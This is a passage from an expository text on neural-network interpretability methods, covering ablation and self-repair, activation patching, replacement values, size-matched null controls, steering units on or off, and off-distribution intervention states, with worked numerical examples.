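The Shapley value and the single ablation measure different things. The single ablation accurately showed that the otherwise intact network plays about as well without neuron 0. The Shapley value averages a unit's contribution over many networks that lack other parts too, so it doesn't correct that result. It also doesn't reveal what a unit computes, as Fakhar and Hilgetag acknowledge. They had to trace the connections to learn that neuron 0 stands for inaction, and they recommend using single lesions to test specific hypotheses rather than to map functions.

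### How later units compensate

A redundant unit can keep doing exactly what it did before the damage, as B does when the experimenter removes A. In compensation, the activation of some other unit changes after the removal.

Suppose that A has an activation of 6 on a photograph of a face and a weight of 0.5 on the label "wig", so it adds 3 to the score. A later unit, C, also supports "wig", with a weight of 1. Other units that respond to the face push C up to 4, while A pushes it down by a third of A's own activation:

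C = max(0, 4 − A/3)

With A at 6, C is 2, and the score is 3 + 2 = 5. The experimenter now sets A to zero. The score loses A's 3 points, but A no longer suppresses C, so C rises from 2 to 4 and adds 2 points. The final score is 4, so A appears to be worth only 1 point, although it contributed 3 directly. If the experimenter removes A and also holds C at 2, the score falls to 2, the full loss of 3 points.

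Here, all the weights stayed the same, and the later layer applied the same formula to a different input. A network can also recover through further training, which changes its weights. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the filters in one layer of VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, and then resumed training. After one pass through the training images, the network was within a percentage point of its original top-five accuracy.

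Most research on compensation concerns language models, where researchers call it self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating response is present before any damage. In the example, C is always 4 − A/3, whether A is 6, 5 or 0, and the ablation only makes this relationship visible.

To test this, they asked four language models whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set these core neurons to a range of values and described each value v as a dose:

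λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the original. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its normal value, 0 sets it to m, and −1 sets it to its value on the partner.

They then measured how much other neurons and similar components contributed to the verdict at each dose. For 68 of the 81 units that the core could influence, the contribution changed with the dose roughly along a straight line. If these units switched on only after damage, their contributions would have stayed flat and then jumped. Of the 68, 52 were "counterweights", which moved in the opposite direction to the core, and 16 moved with it. Lines fitted to doses of +1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at +½ and −½ fairly well. The straight line held only between −1 and +1, and the team tested a single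 task. They had also picked the 81 units for their links to words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for other units.

Under their formula, the usual ways of removing a unit can produce different doses. Suppose a face unit has an activation of 6 on a photograph with a face and 2 on a matching photograph without one. The midpoint is 4 and Δ is −4, so setting the unit to zero is a dose of 2 × 4 / (−4) = −2. Zero is further from the face value than the unit's normal response to a picture with no face. If the two activations were 6 and 5, setting the unit to zero would be a dose of −11. Two experimenters who both "remove the unit" may therefore apply very different interventions, and so may see different amounts of compensation.

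*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the opposite worry, that a backup may be impossible to find in an intact network. Suppose that C is instead max(0, 3 − A). With A at 6, C is 0. Removing C has no effect, and a small change in A leaves C at 0, so C looks like a useless unit that is always at 0. C rises to 3 only when the experimenter removes A, and it then replaces the 3 points that A had contributed. Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant unit can be impossible to tell apart by any measurement of individual units in the intact network.

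They measure the effect of removing each candidate from the intact network, measure it again with the primary units removed, and rank the candidates by how much the effect grows. In the example, C's effect grows from 0 to 3 and the useless unit's stays at 0.

Researchers tested conditional co-ablation on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Earlier research had identified three attention heads that supply the name "Mary" and eight that act as backups. The intact model favoured the right name over the wrong one by a margin of 2.57. Without the three primary heads, the margin fell only to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. With the primary heads removed, conditional co-ablation ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that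 used only the intact model reached 67%, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers instead removed three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the ranking was no better than chance. They also held the eight backups at their normal outputs after removing the primary heads, and the margin fell by a further 0.57, which is good evidence that the backups were compensating.

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. The proof shows that a backup can be completely dormant, but the backups in GPT-2 already contributed 0.57 before any damage, and they contributed more as the team removed more of the primary heads. Ahmad and colleagues tested heads from the same circuit and found that seven of the ten their intervention could reach followed their straight line, all as counterweights. Completely dormant backups may therefore be rare, but a unit that has little effect in the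 intact network can still become very important after damage.

The arithmetic also applies to image classifiers, because it requires only that later units receive the output of earlier ones, but the measured amounts and the proportion of counterweights may not be assumed to be the same. In a plain convolutional classifier, only units in later layers can compensate, because units in the same layer never receive the silenced unit's output. Redundant units can be in the same layer or in different ones. When Prince and colleagues silenced the face units in all layers at once, they also silenced the later face units that might have compensated for the earlier ones, which may be part of why the damage was so clear.

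### Inserting a signal and removing it

In activation patching, an experimenter replaces a unit's activation with the value it takes on a different input, one that calls for the opposite answer. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that patching a unit can change the answer when removing the unit does not, even in a simple network with no compensation.

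The theorem concerns a network that adds up the contributions of several components and gives one answer if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. Let aᵢ be the activation of component i on the image under test, dᵢ its activation on the image that supplies the patch, and wᵢ its weight. Then

patching changes the score by wᵢ(dᵢ − aᵢ)

removing changes the score by −wᵢaᵢ

The first quantity depends on the difference between the two images, and the second only on the image under test. Either can be large while the other is small.

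Khemais's example of redundancy uses at least two identical components. In a version with two, each component has a weight of 1, and the possible answers are "face" and "no face". On a picture of a ball, each component has an activation of −0.5, so the score is −1 and the answer is "no face". On a photograph of a face, each has an activation of 1, so the score is 2 and the answer is "face".

| Intervention on the picture of the ball | Change | New score | Answer |
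|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1 | no face |
| Patch one component from the face photograph | +1.5 | +0.5 | face |
| Remove one component | +0.5 | −0.5 | no face |

Patching either component can change the answer, but removing either one does not. The effect of a patch depends on its direction. Inserting a component's value from the ball photograph into the face photograph lowers the score from 2 to 0.5, and the answer is still "face".

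Suppose a classifier's activations cannot be negative, and a unit that responds to faces is at 0 on a picture of a ball. Setting the unit to zero cannot change anything, but setting it to the value it takes on a face might change the classifier's answer.

Khemais also trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on an artificial memory task. In one of them, patching a single component changed the answer in 85% of cases, but removing the information that component carried still left 57% of the answers correct. Patching can therefore reveal a redundant unit that single ablations miss, though it doesn't show that the network normally relies on that unit alone.

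### What a null result allows one to say

If a network still labels a set of images "wig" after we remove a face unit, that unit was not necessary for giving those images that label while every other unit was available. The unit may still have carried information about faces or contributed to the score. Further tests would make the null result more informative.

The easiest checks on a null result are to confirm that the unit was active on the test images and to measure the class scores as well as the top label. Setting a unit to 0 has no effect if it was already at 0.

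An experimenter can test for redundancy by removing the unit together with other units that respond to faces. Twenty face units form only 190 pairs, but testing larger groups requires sampling or a good guess about which units to remove. If removing the unit still has no effect after the units known to matter are gone, it is unlikely to be a backup for them. To test for compensation, the experimenter can remove the unit while holding later units at their normal values. If the score now falls, those later units had been compensating for the loss.

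A more thorough approach removes the feature instead of the units. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) recommends this for a language model in which removing single units had almost no effect on the predictions, because training had spread each feature over many of them. The experimenter looks for a direction in activation space, meaning a particular combination of units, that distinguishes images with a face from images without one. If h is the list of activations and u is that direction, scaled to a length of 1, then

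h′ = h − (h · u)u

removes whatever part of h lies along u. Suppose two units carry the face feature equally and have activations of 4 and 2. Removing their shared direction takes 3 from each and leaves 1 and −1. The difference between the units survives, along with any other information it carries, but what they had in common is gone. The method depends on finding the right direction, and it can produce values such as −1 that the units would never take on an ordinary image.

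If the scores stay the same after the experimenter removes face information from every layer where a probe can find it, that is good evidence that the network does not use that information for those labels.

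## Telling lost information from mere disturbance

Ablation can also make a unit look more important than it is. When an experimenter replaces a unit's activation, the later layers lose the information it carried about the image, but they also receive a value that may be unlike any they received during training. Accuracy can fall for either reason. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call the first effect deletion and the second spoofing. A spoofed value can make the network treat the image as a different one, for example by indicating a face in an image of a ball. It can also conflict with information from other units and push the later layers into an off-distribution state, a pattern of activations that no ordinary image would produce.

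### Damage with no information lost

Some of the clearest cases come from vision transformers, image models that cut a picture into patches and describe each patch with a list of numbers. Each layer adds its output to these lists, and the running total is called the residual stream. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that in some of these models a few of the numbers are enormous and hardly change from one image to the next. When they set the two largest to zero at one layer of CLIP ViT-L, its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.5% to 59.8%. Setting the same two numbers to their averages instead left accuracy at 75.5%.

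A number that is the same for every image carries no information about any of them, so practically all of the 16-point loss came from the disturbance. The trained network used these numbers as constants, much like the fixed offset b in a filter. The language model LLaMA2-7B has similar constants. Setting four of them to zero lowered its average accuracy on five tests from about 69% to 37%, but setting them to their average values made almost no difference.

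### Choosing a replacement value

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for most units. Suppose a unit's activation averages 12 across all images and is 14 on one photograph. Only the extra 2 distinguishes this photograph from the rest. Setting the unit to its average removes the 2, whereas setting it to zero also removes the constant 12. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) gives this difference as a reason the two methods measure different kinds of importance.

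An average can be an unnatural value too. If a unit is at 6 on photographs with a face and at 0 on the rest, and half of the photographs have a face, its average is 3, a value it never takes. This may be why Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their averages did more damage than setting them to zero, since many units in their networks are probably at zero most of the time.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, suggest replacing a unit's activation with its most common value, on the assumption that each unit has a default value and departs from it only when it detects something. They ablated a random half of the neurons in the attention layers of a vision transformer. Accuracy fell from 80.3% to 47.7% with the most common value and to 48.7% with either the average or zero, differences well within the noise. It fell to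 39.3% when they used the neurons' activations on random pixels.

Resampling usually replaces a unit's activation with its activation on another ordinary image, chosen at random. The unit does take such values, but they carry the other image's content, so a ball may get the activation that belongs to a face. On the scale of doses that Ahmad and colleagues use, the other image determines the dose. Resampling also changes activations more than averaging does. If a unit's activations have variance σ², replacing them with their average changes them by σ² in mean square. Replacing them with independent activations changes them by 2σ², so the typical change is √2, or about 1.4, times as large.

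Giving a network wrong information can do more harm than removing information. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) gave GPT-2 small the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by". When they replaced an early layer's output with its output on another prompt, "Cologne Carnival can be found in", "Yahoo" fell from the model's top prediction to its 95th. Over 500 such pairs of prompts, swapping that layer's output had 2.3 times the effect of setting it to zero, measured by the squared change in the score.

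Li and Janson's own proposal is to search for the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss when the unit is fixed at a

Here the loss measures how far the network's output moves from its normal output. A fixed value carries no information about the particular image, so it deletes everything the unit conveyed about that image, and any extra damage from another uninformative value must be spoofing. No method that chooses its values without regard to the image can produce a lower loss. Resampling, for example, produces the average of the losses for many values of a, which cannot be lower than the smallest of those losses. In practice, as *MIB* (2025) describes, researchers start from the unit's average and adjust it in small steps until the loss stops falling.

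Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences of the "Mary and John" kind. For the median component, the loss with the best constant was 33.0% of the loss with the average, 17.7% of that with resampled values, and 11.1% of that with zero. Most of what the older methods had measured was therefore spoofing. The choice of method also changed which components looked important. As a reference, they replaced each component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. The ranking from this reference had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from the best constants, but only 0.590 with the ranking from zeros.

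These figures come from one small language model, and the choice between zeros and averages can matter much less elsewhere. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), researchers removed units from seven language models, replacing their activations with zeros in one set of tests and with averages in another. In five of the models, where average activations were close to zero, the two sets of results correlated at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, where averages are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541. Checking how far a unit's average activation is from zero can therefore give an experimenter some warning that the choice may matter.

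The best constant also has a weakness, which is that it depends on the test images. If nine in ten of them contain a face, the best constant for a face unit is probably close to its usual value on faces, and the ablated network will process nearly every image as if it contained a face. The small loss would correctly measure how well the network can do on those images without the unit, but it would be poor evidence about whether the unit detects faces. Li and Janson also acknowledge that some spoofing may remain, since any value of a unit may affect the later layers as if it were information about the input.

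### A disturbance of the same size

An experimenter can accept that ablation disturbs the network and measure how much damage a similar disturbance does by itself, instead of looking for a harmless replacement. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, did this for a family of image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks. Attention blocks let each patch draw directly on other patches, while Mamba blocks read the patches in sequence and keep a running summary. Kousar and Zia removed whole blocks, which are much larger than units, but the same calculation works for any group of units.

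Let x be a block's output for one patch, a list of numbers that researchers call channels, and let x̄ be the average output over 256 reference images. Replacing x with x̄ is the same as adding the perturbation

Δ = x̄ − x

because x + Δ = x̄. For the size-matched null, Kousar and Zia added the numbers in Δ to the wrong channels. They drew a random reordering of the channels, Π, used it for every image and every patch, and passed x + ΠΔ to the rest of the network. The table shows an invented example with four channels.

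| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output x | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Average x̄ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Perturbation Δ | −3 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Shuffled perturbation | 2 | −3 | 0 | −1 |
| Sign-flipped perturbation | 3 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

All three perturbations have the same length, √(9 + 0 + 1 + 4) ≈ 3.7, and enter the network at the same point, but only Δ turns the output into the average. After the shuffle, the network receives (7, −2, 2, −1), which is the block's own output plus a change in the wrong direction.

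Shuffling can move a large change into a channel that normally has small values, which may be unusually harmful. The sign-flip null avoids this by keeping each change in its own channel and reversing the sign of about half of them, chosen at random. It is a weaker control because the other channels still receive exactly the real ablation.

The content effect is the difference between the two accuracies:

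C = accuracy under the null − accuracy under the ablation

If C is positive, removing the block's output does more damage than an equally large disturbance at the same place. If C is close to zero, the size and place of the disturbance are enough to explain the damage.

Kousar and Zia measured C on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images for three sizes of MambaVision (T, S and B). They also tested DeiT-Small and Swin-T, two classifiers with attention blocks but no Mamba blocks. For each block they averaged the null over ten shuffles, because a single shuffle can give a misleading estimate. With one shuffle, three blocks of MambaVision-B appeared to have content effects of 0.12 to 0.14 points, but with ten the estimates fell to between 0 and 0.09.

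### One block through the test

Removing L2B4, the first attention block in the third of the network's four stages, hurts MambaVision-T more than removing any other block. Replacing L2B4's output with its average lowers the network's accuracy by 1.13 points, from 82.19% to 81.06%. With 50,000 images, a drop of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance. By the standards of an ordinary ablation study, L2B4 would be the most important block in the network.

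The shuffled perturbations lower accuracy by 1.29 points on average, to 80.90%. The content effect is 80.90 − 81.06 = −0.16 points, so shuffling does slightly more damage than the real ablation. With sign flips, the content effect is −0.21 points. Neither difference is statistically significant after Kousar and Zia correct for testing twelve blocks.

L2B4 looks important partly because removing it causes the largest disturbance of any block, about 0.30 times the size of the residual stream at that point. Its position also matters. Removing either L2B5, another attention block, or L2B1, a Mamba block, causes a disturbance of about 0.19, but the network loses 0.58 points without L2B5 and only 0.08 without L2B1. The network is more sensitive to disturbances at the attention blocks, regardless of what they contain. Kousar and Zia can't separate the effect of block type from that of depth, because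 the Mamba blocks always come first within a stage.

Layer 1 of DeiT-Small, the second of its twelve, gives a very different result. Removing its attention output causes a drop of 9.66 points, and the shuffled perturbations cause a drop of 5.44, so the content effect is +4.22. More than half of the damage comes from disturbance alone, and the rest depends on what the experimenter removed.

### Results for the five models

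Damage and content effects in this table are in percentage points. The pooled effect is the average over all the blocks of a model.

| Model | Average damage per block | Pooled content effect | Largest positive effect in one block | Content share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | −0.02 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | −0.01 | 0.2 | 0.42 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | +0.04 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
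| Swin-T | 1.66 | +0.07 | 1.0 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | −0.11 | 4.2 | 0.91 |

For MambaVision-T, the 90% interval for the pooled effect runs from −0.044 to +0.016 points. Kousar and Zia had decided before the main runs to treat anything within 0.10 points of zero as negligible. The pooled figure alone is not very informative because positive and negative effects cancel. DeiT-Small's pooled effect is also small, even though the effects in its layers range from +4.2 to −8.7. The block-by-block comparison is better evidence. Five layers of DeiT-Small and six blocks of Swin-T had significant positive content effects, compared with one block in each MambaVision model.

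That comparison needs a caveat, which Kousar and Zia make themselves. MambaVision's blocks do little damage to begin with, and a block that costs 0.1 points can hardly have a content effect of 1 point. They therefore also calculated the content share,

R = √(ΣC² / Σd²)

where d is the damage from removing each block, and they corrected C² for sampling noise. A share of 0 means that the nulls reproduce the damage of every block, and a share of 1 means that the content effects are as large as the damage. By this measure MambaVision-T is similar to Swin-T, and only DeiT-Small stands out. So MambaVision is unusual mainly in how little it suffers from the loss of any one block. For MambaVision-B, the share is too noisy to distinguish from zero.

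The null doesn't measure disturbance perfectly either. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the shuffled perturbations caused a drop of 10.1 points and the real ablation a drop of only 1.4, probably because the shuffle put large changes into channels that are normally quiet. A harsh null could in principle hide a real loss of content by doing as much damage in another way. In MambaVision-T this would have to happen in block after block, under both kinds of null, which seems unlikely. Kousar and Zia also replaced each block's output with its output on a random other image. This ranked the blocks in nearly the same order as ordinary ablation did, with a correlation of 0.96.

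The measured content effect also depends on the images and the reference averages. On larger versions of the pictures, the pooled content effect for MambaVision-T was +0.23 points when Kousar and Zia recalculated the averages at that size, but almost zero when they reused the old ones. On pictures with added noise, the first Mamba block had a content effect of +4.1 points, compared with +0.08 on clean pictures. A content effect of zero on one set of images therefore doesn't show that a block never contributes.

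### Removing a whole group

Nor does it show that a block carries no information, since other blocks may compensate for its loss. When Kousar and Zia removed all six attention blocks of MambaVision-T, accuracy fell by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the losses from removing each one alone. Removing all six Mamba blocks lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, or 3.7 times the corresponding sum. Across the three models, removing all the blocks of one type lowered accuracy by between 3.7 and 8.4 times the sum of the single losses.

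When a null covers a whole group of blocks, giving each block its own shuffle makes the null milder simply because perturbations that used to point the same way no longer do. Two perturbations of length 1 add up to a length of 2 if they point the same way, but only about 1.4 if they are at right angles. Kousar and Zia therefore ran a second version with one shared shuffle for all the blocks in a stage. For the attention blocks, separate shuffles caused a drop of 4.2 points and shared ones a drop of 7.8. Even against the harsher null, the group had a content effect of 12.8 points.

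L2B4 belongs to this group, so its near-zero result in the single-block test did not show that it was idle. The attention blocks carry a lot of content that the network needs, but the network can usually work without any one of them. The evidence for pairs of blocks is much weaker. Among the four pairs of attention blocks that interacted most strongly, only L2B4 and L2B5 caused significantly more damage when ablated together than perturbations with a shared shuffle did.

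### Random units as a control

The more common control is to remove the same number of random units. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five selected attention heads from a language model lowered its score on a set of mathematics problems by about 41%, while removing five random heads lowered it by about 6%. This is good evidence that the selected heads matter more for mathematics than most heads do. It doesn't show why, because random heads differ from the selected ones in the information they carry, the size of their outputs and their position in the network.

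Sun and colleagues' constants show how this reasoning can mislead. As a control, they set an equal number of ordinary activations to zero in their language models and found no loss of performance. The usual reasoning would conclude that the enormous activations carried information about the input, yet they carried almost none. In *Outliers by Design*, Mihovch reports a similar contrast in a vision transformer. Setting unusually large activations to zero halved its accuracy, from 84.8% to 42.4%, while setting the same proportion of random activations to zero barely changed it. Without a control that matches the size of the disturbance, this result can't show how much information the large activations carried.

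The position of the removed layers can distort the comparison in the other direction. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), removing random layers from a small language model did more damage on average than removing the same number of targeted layers. Some of the random selections included early layers that were essential to the model.

Researchers can also match the size of what they remove. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds random features to the control set until the set's total contribution to the residual stream is about as large as that of the chosen features. This is an improvement, but the control still deletes whatever the random features carried, so it compares the loss of one kind of content with the loss of another. A size-matched null instead compares a loss of content with a disturbance that leaves the original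 output in place.

The difference between lost information and disturbance matters for the face units in AlexNet, which Prince and colleagues compared with random units. Setting a unit to zero changes it by exactly its activation, so the categories that activated the face units most were also disturbed most. Those categories tended to lose the most accuracy, but disturbance alone could produce a similar pattern. A size-matched null would help separate the two. On each image, the experimenter would add the same changes to other units in the same layers, then check whether dog breeds and seat belts still lost the most accuracy.

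### Which content was lost

If that test gave a clearly positive content effect, the damage would depend on the direction of the change as well as its size and place. Kousar and Zia warn that this is slightly weaker than it sounds, because the later layers may be especially sensitive to some directions for reasons unrelated to what the block computed. Their sign-flip and resampling checks make that explanation less likely for single blocks in MambaVision but don't rule it out.

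Even if the network did lose content, C doesn't show what that content was, because it is a single number based on right and wrong labels. The 4.2 points in DeiT-Small could reflect the loss of edges, textures, object positions, or several of these. Calculating C separately for each label would narrow the possibilities, but, as with the face units, a list of affected labels wouldn't identify the content.

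Guo and colleagues controlled what the replacement had in common with the original in GPT-2 small. Each prompt combined a subject with a relation, such as being a citizen of a country. They measured a swap's effect as the mean squared change in the score divided by twice the score's variance, so 0 means no change and 1 is the value expected if the new score were unrelated to the original. For the early layer, the effect was 0.214 when the two prompts shared neither the subject nor the relation, 0.172 when they shared the subject, and 0.081 when they shared the relation. That layer therefore seems to carry mainly the relation. The pattern reversed in a later attention layer, where sharing the subject reduced the effect from 0.067 to 0.014.

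An experimenter could do the same with photographs, taking replacement activations from pictures that also contain a face and from pictures that don't. If only the replacements from pictures without a face caused much damage, the block would be carrying information about the face or about something that usually accompanies one, such as hair, skin or the outline of a head.

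## Forcing units on or off

An experimenter can also put information into a network instead of taking it away. If a network is processing a picture of a ball and the experimenter sets its face units to the values they take for a picture of a face, the network may output "face". This kind of experiment comes closest to the case of the patient who saw a face on a ball when current went through his brain.

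### How overriding works

To override a network, the experimenter chooses a set of units and a direction in which to push them. A common direction is the difference between two averages:

v = (average activations on pictures of faces) − (average activations on other pictures)

The experimenter then chooses a strength, λ, and adds λv to the activations h while the network processes a new picture:

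h′ = h + λv

Finally, the experimenter checks whether the network answers as if the picture had a face in it. Suppose a unit averages 6 on faces and 2 on everything else, so its entry in v is 4. On a picture of a ball, its activation is 1. With λ = 1 it rises to 5, which it might well reach on a real face. With λ = 5 it rises to 21, which is probably higher than any photograph would produce. A negative λ lowers the unit's activation instead.

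Researchers treat overriding as evidence that units are sufficient for an answer, and ablation as evidence that they are necessary. Units are necessary if the network can't give the answer without them. They are sufficient if activating them produces the answer even when nothing in the picture supports it, provided the rest of the network is working. Neither property implies the other. If two face units are redundant, each is sufficient but not necessary, so ablating them one at a time misses both. Overriding units one at a time would miss a pair that the network needs together, because each is necessary but not sufficient.

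### Driving and suppressing faces in Topo-Omni

AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, forced units both on and off. Their model, Topo-Omni, takes pictures, video, sound and text, and answers in words. They built it from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B by giving every unit a fixed position on a two-dimensional sheet and training neighbouring units to respond alike. They trained it on 4,364 videos captioned by the original model, without brain data or category labels.

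They then looked for face units by showing the model videos that neuroscientists use to find face regions in people. A compact patch of units in the vision part of the model responded more to faces than to any other category. The preference was reliable but modest, at about a third of a standard deviation (d′ = 0.36). Across ten kinds of stimuli, the patch's average responses correlated at 0.88 with those of the human fusiform face area. A version of the model trained without the spatial rule had about as many selective units, but they were scattered across the sheet.

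AlKhamissi and colleagues used these videos to calculate v for each category, which is the average activation on that category minus the average on all the others. They drove a region by adding a multiple of v to its most selective units, and suppressed it by subtracting a multiple of v from them. They measured the results on videos they had not used to find the units.

| Intervention | Effect on the model's answers |
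|---|---|
| Drive 15% of the face-selective units | Reports a face for nearly all stimuli |
| Drive body, scene or object units | Similar bias towards that category, but much weaker |
| Suppress the top 10% of face-selective units | Face identification falls to near zero; bodies, scenes and objects largely spared |
| Suppress body, scene or object units | Face identification falls only modestly |

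AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the regions are "both necessary and sufficient for category-level perception". On the project page, they make the same claim about face perception specifically.

The model could still identify bodies, scenes and objects, so suppressing the face units did not just damage it in general. The held-out videos make it unlikely that the effect depends on peculiarities of the clips used to find the units. The effects are also very large. The other nine tenths of the face-selective units evidently could not make up for the suppressed tenth, which is unusual given the small or invisible effects of ablation in other networks.

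The evidence that these units are necessary is weaker than it looks, though, because suppression subtracts from their activations instead of removing their information. With λ = −1, the unit that averages 6 on faces falls to 2, its average on pictures without a face. Li and Janson call this kind of intervention spoofing. Giving the model a false signal that no face is present could reduce face identification to zero even if the model could identify faces without any information from those units.

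The comparison with other regions also has gaps. The paper reports how suppressing the scene units affects face identification but not scene identification, so it's unclear whether that suppression had much effect. The body and scene units (d′ = 0.21 for both) were less selective than the face units, and the object units (0.14) were less selective still. If activations vary by similar amounts in all these regions, the vectors for the other categories were shorter and changed the model's activations less. That could explain part of the difference between regions. The experiment had no control with random units or with a disturbance of the same size.

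AlKhamissi and colleagues report neither the value of λ nor the wording of the question they put to the model. Both matter because a weak push could produce the answer "face" in a forced choice between four categories, whereas an open question would require a stronger one. Even a perfect result on both tests would only show an effect on the answer, since directly raising or lowering the score for the word "face" would also pass them. The face units are in the vision part of the model, well before the layers that choose words, so they are less likely to merely encode an answer. But the later layers may still not process the imposed activity as they would process activity caused by a real face.

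### States that no picture produces

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show how easily an intervention creates an off-distribution state. Take two units, and suppose that all pictures of faces give activations within a distance r of some central point c. On a graph with one unit on each axis, these activations fill a disc. One face is at the right-hand edge of the disc, at c + (r, 0), and another at the top edge, at c + (0, r). The experimenter takes the first unit's activation from the first face and the second unit's from the second:

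mixed state = c + (r, r)

distance from c = √(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r

Each activation occurs for some real face, but the combination lies outside the disc. Other mixtures stay inside it. With r = 5, for example, taking the first number from (3, 4) and the second from (4, 3) gives (3, 3), which is about 4.2 from the centre. But Grant and colleagues prove that for any convex shape other than a box with sides parallel to the axes, some mixtures will fall outside. Such a box is the exception because the value of one unit doesn't limit the value of another.

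They then measured three common kinds of intervention in large language models, including adding a difference between averages, as in Topo-Omni. All three produced states that were further from the natural states they were meant to imitate than one would expect from comparing natural states with each other. Some researchers deliberately go much further, multiplying a feature's activation by up to 15.

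An off-distribution state can be harmless. Suppose the next layer uses only the sum of two units. Raising one by 2 and lowering the other by 2 may produce a pair of values that no picture would, but the sum stays the same and so does everything after it. In general, a change d makes no difference to the next layer's weights W if

W(h + d) = Wh

It doesn't affect a claim about the network's answer, but it would affect a claim about what each of the two units contributes.

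Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but influences the answer under the intervention. Their example has four units, h₁ to h₄, which feed three units in the next layer:

p = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

q = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

z = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

Their two classes can stand for faces and balls. The network answers "face" if p + q + z is above zero. There are two faces and two balls, and the difference between the averages is v = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

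| Picture | h₁ to h₄ | p | q | z | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First face | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | face |
| Second face | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | face |
| First ball | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no face |
| Second ball | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no face |
| First ball + v | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | face |
| Second ball + v | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | face |

Adding v changes the answer for both balls. With v added, the second ball puts the next layer in exactly the same state as the first face does. The first ball activates only z, which is at zero for every real picture. An experimenter who looked only at the answers would count both as successes, although the result for the first ball shows nothing about how the network recognises faces.

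As a safeguard, Grant and colleagues suggest moving the altered state back to the nearest mixture of natural face states. For the first ball this is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the answer returns to "no face", which they take to confirm that the original success came from leaving the natural range. But the second ball moves to the same point and its answer also returns to "no face", even though it had reached a natural state in the next layer. This happens because the point is the average of the two faces, which this network doesn't recognise as a face. The safeguard can therefore reject a good intervention as well as a bad one.

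A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, the network can choose a third label, whose score depends partly on a number representing the context. On natural inputs, the network never chooses this label while the number is below 1. After the intervention, it switches to this label once the number passes 0.75. An experimenter who tested only contexts below 0.75 would see the expected answer every time.

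### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already built a case in which an intervention works perfectly through the wrong units. Their network takes a number x and returns it unchanged, by way of three units:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Only h₃ carries the signal from input to output. The first unit varies with x but is disconnected, because the output doesn't depend on it. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always zero.

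Suppose the input is 1 and the experimenter wants the network to behave as if it were 5. Copying h₃ from a run with input 5 does this, while copying h₁ or h₂ alone changes nothing. The experimenter can also copy a direction, which means changing the activations only along one particular combination of units:

h′ = h + (s − t)v

Here v has length 1, and s and t measure how far the activations for 5 and for 1 extend along it. If v is an equal mixture of h₁ and h₂, which is (1, 1, 0)/√2, then s − t = 4/√2, and the activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2·2 + 1 = 5.

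The intervention therefore succeeded completely without touching h₃. It read the difference between the two inputs from the disconnected unit and wrote half of it into the dormant unit, whose weight of 2 doubled it back to the full difference.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small, on the "Mary and John" sentences. They copied activations into the model from the same sentence with the two names in the opposite order, and measured how much of the right name's lead over the wrong one disappeared. Earlier research had found that one layer contributed very little to this task. Yet using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until copying it has the desired effect, they found a direction in that layer that removed 46.7% of the lead. Copying the whole layer increased the lead by 8%.

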